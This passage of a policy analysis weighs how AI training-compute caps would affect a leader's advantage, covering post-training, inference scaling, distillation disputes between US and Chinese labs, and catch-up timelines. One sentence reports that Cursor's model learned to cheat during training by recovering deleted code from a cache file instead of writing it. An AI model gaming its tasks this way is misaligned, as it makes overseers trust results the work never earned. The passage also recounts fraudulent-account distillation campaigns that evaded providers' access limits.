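The largest gain was on Cursor's own test, whose tasks closely resemble the model's training tasks. The gains on public tests were smaller, though still substantial. But Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training, 5.7 times as much as Moonshot used. The additional training could fit under a limit of 10^23 FLOP only if Moonshot had used less than 2 × 10^22, and training a trillion-parameter model takes far more.

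Training with more computation also requires more tasks. As Composer 2.5 learned to solve most of its training problems, Cursor had to keep finding or creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. The model also got better at cheating. In one exercise, it recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of writing it again.

Another coding company, Cognition, got less from a similar approach. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company expanded its systems to provide about a hundred times more computation for reinforcement learning. Starting from the same pretrained model as before, Cognition had raised its score on a software test by 11 percent, with training still under way.

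### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally, its benefits will run out once the model does them every time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two mid-sized models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems on the first try. But when each model had 1,024 tries per problem, the trained version often solved fewer than the original, which suggests that training had made it more consistent but less versatile.

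The result was different on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved. Training raised one model's first-try success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its success within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the trained model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, and 12.7 percent used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies might have appeared in a larger sample of the original model's answers, so they were not necessarily new. In practice, though, a model that almost never uses a strategy is little better off than one that lacks it.

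Each of these training runs would have needed about 3 × 10^21 FLOP even if every answer had been the maximum length allowed. That is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

The argument that a cap preserves a lead depends on further training producing larger gains for developers who start with better models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles, because chess let them control everything a model had seen. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, the models with better pretraining improved faster and performed better at the end. The pattern also held for a language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. None of their models had more than a billion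 parameters, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in leading models. However, Cursor saw a similar relationship in a model with 30 billion parameters.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning also work best together. In one of the small chess models, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds in theory that this share rises at first and later falls, and that pretraining should always get the largest share. A developer allowed only to post-train would therefore probably gain less from each additional operation than one free to choose how to divide compute between the two.

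### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

At inference, a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, which lets it break a problem into parts and notice mistakes, or it can try the problem many times and submit the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as with code that has tests.

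In practice, a model's attempts at a problem are not independent, because it tends to fail in the same way each time. Before its extra training, the model left two-thirds of the BoxNet puzzles unsolved even with 1,024 tries at each.

In 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far such methods could replace training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* summarizes their rule of thumb that a technique can typically cut training compute by a factor of about ten but requires 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

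Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule against newer models as part of a MIRI fellowship. To score 70 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Both figures fall within the older range.

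Extra inference compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores leveled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. This partly answers the concern Ord (2025) raised in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers could get around limits on training compute by using more compute for inference instead. But Ruiloba Portilla had few data points, mostly guessed at the training compute of closed models, and did not look at repeated attempts.

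Longer reasoning may also favor the leader. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, having used nine times as much computation to train the larger one. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional reasoning as the smaller one. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Across tests, the larger model's advantage was greatest on the hardest problems, which matter most for a technological lead.

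### Tools and agent software

A language model by itself only produces text. Agent software lets it search files, run programs, read the results and try again, and controls what the model sees at each step. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early methods of this kind, along with better prompts and ways of choosing among several answers. They estimated that getting the same improvement from a larger training run would have taken more than five times as much compute for most methods, and more than twenty times as much for some. Methods that involved additional training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

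Those models were much weaker than today's, and Davidson and colleagues compared published results instead of running experiments. But agent software still visibly affects scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed 64.8 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Cursor's tests and 77.3 percent in OpenAI's report, which used OpenAI's own setup. Refusals on three tasks explain part of the gap. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual with Cursor's software and 73.0 percent in Moonshot's report, almost as high as Composer 2's score. On that test, better software might have raised the score nearly as much as Cursor's first round of training did.

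Agent programs can only bring out what a model is able to do, so the gains from improving them should shrink as they get better. These gains are also hard for a leader to keep to itself, because a rival can copy a good design without access to the leader's model weights.

### What 10^23 FLOP could buy

If an American company used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its best model before the MIRI draft took effect, the 10^23 FLOP allowed for a further training run would be 0.02 percent of that. R1-Zero's 3.75 percent would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 200 times the limit.

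The budget is not trivial in absolute terms. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of that capacity. At those rates, 10^23 FLOP would take 140,000 to 560,000 chip-hours, more than all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took.

However, a larger model uses up a fixed budget faster, which leaves fewer attempts and fewer updates (Wilhelm, 2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*). The usual approximation, also used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), is that a model with N active parameters needs 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to learn from it. The table assumes that the leading model has one trillion active parameters and compares it with one that has 32 billion, as Kimi K2.5 does. It leaves out the extra compute needed for very long texts.

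| What 10^23 FLOP buys | 1 trillion active parameters | 32 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated and learned from | 12.5 billion | 390 billion |
| Short attempts (10,000 tokens) | 1.25 million | 39 million |
| Long attempts (500,000 tokens) | 25,000 | 780,000 |
| Long tasks, with 64 attempts each | 390 | 12,000 |

For the leading model, this is less reinforcement learning than the 18.7 billion tokens Olmo 3 learned from. It could be enough to teach the model a specialized skill where answers are short and can be graded reliably, but not to improve it broadly at long programming or research projects.

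Another 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would do almost nothing for skills that the company had already trained heavily. Shen and colleagues found that, until a model nears its performance limit, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about the same amount to its score. If a tenth of the original 5 × 10^26 FLOP had gone into reinforcement learning, another 10^23 would increase that part by 0.2 percent, and the model would gain less than a thousandth of what a tenfold increase would bring. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the company could add another 5 × 10^26, which would be more than a tenfold increase.

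The company could get more from the smaller budget by generating attempts first, as ordinary inference, and then training only on the best ones. It could then use all 10^23 operations to learn from about 17 billion selected tokens. As with distillation, the computation used to generate them apparently would not count toward the limit. However, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training models to imitate selected answers made them forget other skills more often than reinforcement learning did.

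Inspectors might also find the limit hard to check. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. But reinforcement learning consists mostly of running the model, and Morrison and colleagues describe that part as functionally identical to serving customers. To detect this training, inspectors would have to find the much smaller share of the work that changes the weights.

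The leader's records of past experiments would help it use its compute budget well. Morrison and colleagues report that experiments and failed attempts took 91 to 93 percent of the compute used for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, and the leader would already have done much of this kind of work.

### Why chips would still matter

A low cap on training would free many chips for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, and that about half of it went to research and training. If most of that work became illegal, the company could nearly double the computing power it used to run models. A country with more chips could run more copies of its models, let them reason longer and have them produce more training data.

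The best national figures cover all AI chips, not just those used for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. A separate estimate puts smuggled chips at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

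The American share of inference capacity is probably higher than 72 percent, because the newest chips are especially good at inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Export controls keep many of the newest chips from China, and Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

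If the United States used a sevenfold advantage in chips to apply seven times as much inference compute to every problem, Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply that scores would improve as much as they would with four to six times the training compute, but only until they leveled off.

China could also reason as long as the United States does about its most important problems by working on fewer of them. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 percent of that of the largest American center. If it ran a model with a trillion active parameters at 10 percent of the center's theoretical speed, it could produce about 200,000 answers a day, each with 1.6 million tokens of reasoning. That would be plenty for a weapons program or a national research project, but far too little to automate a large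 economy.

### The comparison with weapons simulation

Weapons simulation under a test ban and post-training under a compute cap are both legal substitutes for a forbidden activity, and both seem to work better for whoever is ahead. But a developer can test a post-trained model the same day to see whether it has improved, while a test ban prevents states from checking a simulation's predictions with a nuclear test. The developer therefore needs a good model and reliable graders to trust the result, but not an archive of earlier training runs.

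Using more inference is closer to making better use of an existing arsenal, because it doesn't change the model. Epoch AI observes that when a model can already solve a task sometimes, more inference is often a more efficient way to improve the results than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of inference.

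How much the leader could gain from improving its existing models depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it could keep adding new abilities to its best model for some time, which no weapons laboratory can do for its weapons with simulation alone. Under the MIRI draft, it could train only a few narrow skills, and most other improvements would have to come from inference and agent software.

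## Does distillation protect the leader's advantage or spread it?

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Under a compute cap, the leader could use its grandfathered models to teach new ones small enough to be legal. A trailing power could do the same with any strong model it could download or query. Distillation can therefore help either side, depending mainly on who has access to the best teachers.

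### What a student learns from

The original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trains a student on the teacher's output probabilities. A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it writes one. After "She poured the tea into the", a teacher might give "cup" 60 percent, "pot" 15 percent and "violin" almost nothing. A student trained on ordinary text sees only which word came next, but the probabilities also show it which other words would have been reasonable, so it learns more from each sentence.

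A developer generally needs the teacher's weights to read all these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models do not reveal enough for this method. Their customers can still collect the teacher's written answers and train a student to reproduce them. If customers can also obtain the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn how to reach those answers. Lambert thinks this is probably why Google began hiding the reasoning of its Gemini models. Customers can also have the teacher grade a student's attempts or write new tasks for it.

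### When a teacher saves computation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the original method at Apple, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured how badly each model predicted text, a quantity called cross-entropy, and found a formula that matched the students' errors to within about 1 percent. In words, it is:

student's error = teacher's error + (difficulty of imitating this teacher × student's limitations)

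The student's limitations shrink as it gets more parameters and training tokens, but each further increase helps less. How hard the teacher is to imitate depends on how good it is compared with what the student could have become by learning from ordinary text. A better teacher makes fewer errors but is harder to imitate, and beyond some point improving the teacher makes the student worse. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error. In some experiments the student did better than its teacher, which the formula, taken literally, does not allow.

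Whether distillation saves computation depends on whether the teacher already exists. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce one student, the student is worse than if the whole budget had gone to training it directly. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does with the same computation, up to a threshold that is higher for larger students. With enough computation and data, ordinary training always produces an equally good model.

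A compute cap would create good conditions for distillation, because the grandfathered teachers would already exist and the cap might stop developers from reaching the compute level at which ordinary training catches up. But Busbridge and colleagues used models far smaller than today's leading ones and measured only how well they predicted English web text, so their results don't show how large the benefit would be for reasoning or programming.

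Much would also depend on whether the cap counted the computation used to run the teacher. Suppose the leader used a teacher with one trillion active parameters to train a student with 100 billion, and inspectors approved the method. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would let the student learn from 1.7 trillion tokens. Running the teacher on the same text, at two operations per parameter for each token, would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the limit, but the draft apparently would not count it because it is inference. If it did count, the student could learn from only about 385 billion tokens. Excluding inference therefore helps a developer that has both a good teacher and spare chips to run it.

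### Different benefits for leader and follower

For the leader, distillation mainly makes AI cheaper to run, because the leader already has the teacher and a student usually comes close to its teacher without overtaking it. But Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He also says that leading developers keep some models in-house to produce training data. Under a low cap, the leader could keep doing this for years with a model that nobody could legally train again.

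A trailing power has more to gain from distillation than the leader, because the teacher model is better than any model of its own. If both sides had equal access to the best teacher, the gap between them would shrink, but in practice their access differs.

| Teacher | What the student can learn from | Who can cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own model | Probabilities, reasoning and answers | Nobody, unless an agreement restricts distillation |
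| Another developer's open model | The same, but usually from a weaker model | Nobody, once people have copies |
| A closed model sold over the internet | Answers, and sometimes reasoning | The owner, imperfectly |
| A closed model that its owner keeps in-house | Nothing | The owner already has |

The strongest open models are now mostly Chinese, so they have helped American developers more than Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its own model, Inkling. It could do this legally, whereas the terms of use for GPT and Claude prohibit it. A Chinese company that wants to learn from a model better than its own has to query a closed American one.

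### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had tried to extract their models' abilities, as Lawfare recounts. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says three Chinese companies got around this through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The companies focused on reasoning, programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

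The US government soon took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities, mostly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But he also thought they were building on "fragile foundations" that might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

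On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them, a distinction that The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* emphasizes.

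Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact on a model released so soon afterwards. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, so Moonshot could have used some from Fable 5 in the last stage of training, but it had very little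 time to shape the whole model with them.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of double standards and of protecting a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry had made similar points in July, and CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that it denied Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

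The ministry is right that American developers distill Chinese models, as Inkling shows. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. It is less clear whether getting around such a refusal is illegal. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global, in *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that American companies had therefore chosen to lobby instead of suing.

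American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

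### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Using Anthropic's counts of exchanges, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens of comparable examples. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expects the effect on its next model to be negligible. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the companies may have distilled other models too.

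In his later article, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Developers mostly use a teacher's answers early in post-training, to give a model its first examples of a skill. The reinforcement learning that follows now contributes more to the final result, and it requires the student's own attempts, which no teacher can supply. Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits what Busbridge and colleagues found. He builds open models and has used distilled data for them, so he has some interest in defending the practice.

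Other commentators reach similar conclusions. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than technology giants with plenty of their own data.

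The more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common in China, but not how much it contributes. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to write plans for teams of programming agents. If old American models are still useful for distillation, restricting access to the newest ones would prevent only some of it.

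Anthropic expects more from such restrictions. Its *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both distillation and China's illicit access to chips. The paper does not separate the two effects, and it notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and has long supported export controls, so its estimate deserves some caution.

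Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time, especially on skills they had just begun to work on, but nobody has shown that it explains most of their progress. A low cap could make distillation more important by leaving less compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that distillation contributed more before developers expanded that kind of training. A Chinese developer could also query the same teacher model for years instead of switching whenever a better one appeared.

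A student trained entirely on a teacher's text, as in the earlier example, would use 1.7 trillion tokens, 4 to 11 times as many as Lambert thinks Moonshot and MiniMax collected together. Under a cap, American companies would have a stronger reason to refuse access to their models, because they could no longer restore a lost lead by training a larger one. But they earn their money by selling that access. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely.

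### Counting the teacher's computation

An agreement could try to remove the advantage of distillation by changing how it counts compute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would count every earlier computation whose result could have affected a model, unless a person had significantly changed the material in between. A student model's total would therefore include the compute used to train its teacher, wherever and whenever that training took place.

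According to Busbridge and colleagues, a developer does better to train a model directly than to distill it when all of the teacher's compute is counted toward a single student, which is their least favorable case for distillation. Aguirre's rule would count the teacher's compute in full toward every student, so a developer could not divide it among several.

The rule's effect on each side would depend on the cap. If negotiators added it to the MIRI draft, any teacher trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would put its students over the limit before their training began. Neither side could legally distill the leading models, including the open ones. The leader could no longer make cheaper students from those models but would keep the teachers. The trailing power would lose one of its quickest legal ways to gain similar abilities, so the rule would help preserve the gap.

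Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the rule would probably burden the leader more. Suppose a teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A trailing developer with only enough chips for a run of 10^26 could distill it and reach a total of 4 × 10^26, well within the limit. A leader with plenty of chips could use at most 7 × 10^26 on a student of the same teacher, instead of the full 10^27. Developers would also have to choose their teachers carefully, because distilling four separate models of that size would put any student over the ceiling. The American agencies list 18 models that Moonshot distilled.

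The rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors in a Chinese data center could estimate how much computation went into the student, but the teacher might have been trained in California years earlier, and developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Inspectors would also have to find out where the student's training data came from. A good deal of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so even a developer that never distilled on purpose might have trouble proving that it hadn't.

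The owners of closed models could help detect secret distillation, since they can see who queries their models. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But China might not accept evidence from its companies' American competitors. Without detection, the rule would favor a side that distilled in secret over one that counted honestly.

### Why nuclear test data did not spread this way

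Weapons laboratories never had to balance secrecy against sales. Governments kept detailed test data to themselves, though they gave some help to allies such as Britain and France.

The nuclear equivalent of distillation would be for Chinese scientists to send thousands of warhead designs to Livermore, receive the predicted energy of each explosion, and adjust their own simulation codes until the results matched Livermore's. No government would offer that service, but an AI company offers something similar to millions of customers and cannot always tell who they are.

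American companies could come closer to the secrecy around nuclear test data by keeping their best models in-house or selling access only to approved users. Anthropic restricted access in this way in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If every leading company did either under a cap, distillation would mostly benefit the leader. But the companies would give up much of their revenue, and they could not take back the open models and answers that others already had.

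## Can a country that is behind catch up under the same cap?

Under a cap, a country that is behind can catch up by increasing the size of its training runs up to the limit, or by waiting until methods improve enough that a run within the limit can produce a model as good as the leader's old ones. If the cap is above the size of today's runs, the country could probably catch up within a few years. If the cap is far below that size and the leader keeps its old models, a lead that is now several months could last for most of a decade or longer.

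### The gap in late 2026

Most estimates of the gap compare open models with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

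These figures depend heavily on the date used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, would make the lag 52 days. The figures also depend on the choice of test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that on another index from the same testing company, Kimi scored 55 at launch, two points more than Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

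Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture.

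It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average has risen slightly since October 2025, when it was three months. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cybersecurity has shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

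Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Estimates for the two countries as a whole fall in the same range. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as the United States tightens controls on chips and distillation. Estimates made outside the companies cannot include models they have not released.

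Brookings, an American think tank, objects to measuring the lead in months. It argues that two countries this close are level for practical purposes, and that the rate of progress matters as much as the position at any one time. A lag in months also records only how long ago the leader reached a given score. It predicts how long the follower will take to catch up only if the follower can advance as fast as the leader did, and a cap could prevent that.

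The gap in models is small compared with the roughly sevenfold American advantage in chips. Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, puts the chip advantage at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack considers this advantage the real American lead, equivalent to several years, and puts the lead in research at only a few months.

### How long catching up would take

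A simple model can show how the height of a cap affects the lead. The numbers below are an illustration and not a forecast.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 in today's terms. Suppose the leader trained its best model with C operations before the agreement, the cap is K, and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year. A country that trains at the cap matches the leader's old model once K × a^t = C, which takes

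t = ln(C / K) / ln(a) years.

Let C be 5 × 10^26 and K be 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The country then has to make up a factor of 500. This takes about 5.7 years if efficiency triples each year, or about 15 years if efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year.

The trailing country would also keep its old models. If its best one had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, no new legal model would beat even that one for the first 3.6 years (at a = 3), so both countries would go on using their old models and the tenfold gap between them would not change. New models would close the gap over the next 2.1 years. After that, the leader's old model would be obsolete, and both countries would be training equally good models at the cap.

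If there were no cap and training compute and efficiency both tripled each year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and the follower would reach the leader's present level in just over a year. Under the low cap, the gap in capability is the same size but takes more than five times as long to close.

A cap of 10^27 works differently because the leader has not reached it yet. If both countries triple their training compute each year, the leader goes from 5 × 10^26 to the cap in about seven and a half months, and can then improve only through better methods. A follower now training at 5 × 10^25 needs runs twenty times larger, which takes about 2.7 years. Once the leader reaches the cap, its advantage in training compute shrinks threefold each year until the follower reaches the cap too.

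The table shows how long it takes until the two countries' best models are equal, on the same assumptions.

| Cap (FLOP) | Old models stay, a = 3 | Old models stay, a = 1.5 | Models above the cap retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5.7 years | 15.3 years | At once |
| 10^25 | 3.6 years | 9.6 years | At once |
| 10^26 | 1.5 years | 4.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10^27 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |

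If old models stay in use, the lead ends soonest under a cap between the sizes of the two countries' current training runs. At a = 3, this cap is about 1.6 × 10^26, and the countries draw level in about a year. A lower cap makes the leader's old models harder to match, and a higher one lets the leader scale up further before it has to stop.

If the agreement retires every model trained with more compute than the cap allows, a low cap removes the lead instead of prolonging it. Neither country could use its best models, and both could immediately train new ones up to the same limit. Whether the agreement exempts existing models therefore matters more to the leader's advantage than the exact level of the cap.

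Retiring models fairly would be hard, though. American companies could delete their closed models, but nobody could recall the downloaded copies of open Chinese ones. Inspectors could stop large data centers from running those copies, but smaller users could keep running them. A rule meant to treat both sides equally might leave China with the best surviving models.

### What the calculation leaves out

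The model leaves out everything else the leader could legally do with its old models, such as training them further, distilling them or giving them more time to reason. Most of this would lengthen the lead. It also leaves out cheating, theft and Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which would shorten the lead.

The example probably also starts with too large a gap. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a tenfold difference is a lag of more than a year, but most measurements of the lag fall between three and ten months. A four-month lag is only about a twofold difference. Chinese companies may be training larger models than the example assumes, or getting more from their compute. Under a cap of 10^24, however, the size of the initial gap hardly affects the result. A four-month lead would stay the same for five years and disappear over the next eight months.

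The assumption that both countries have equally good methods matters more. If the follower's methods were always a year behind, it would need one more year to match the leader's old model, and the leader's know-how would keep its new models a year ahead of the follower's.

More chips could help the leader keep such an advantage, even if nobody could use them for a larger training run. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast, because it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. If the American company kept its discoveries secret, it would gain nearly a year of progress on its rival in every year of the agreement. But such know-how leaks, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

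China's training compute could grow faster or slower than the assumed tripling each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and China has less access to the best chips than most countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect the Horinger center, one of the largest in China, to remain far behind the largest American one until at least 2028.

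But one training run does not require all of a country's chips. If each of the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the center could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in nearly five months. China could therefore reach the higher cap well before the 2.7 years in the example if it devoted most of the center to one model. It would still need other chips for the experiments that precede such a run. The largest American center could complete the same run in about ten days and then start another.

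At the lower cap, the difference in chips hardly matters for training. Horinger could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours, and the American center would need about 14 minutes.

### Whether a large gap in compute still matters

Effective compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that additional compute brings diminishing returns, so models trained on small budgets will eventually perform nearly as well as the best ones. If so, a country could nearly match the leader's capabilities long before it matched the leader's effective compute.

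Their argument begins with a formula for how badly a language model predicts text when its developer divides a budget of C operations sensibly between model size and data:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can remove the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the error shrinks more and more slowly as computation increases. By this formula, going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the error by 0.18, while going from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 lowers it by only 0.03. With today's methods, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have an error about 7 percent higher than one trained with 500 times as much.

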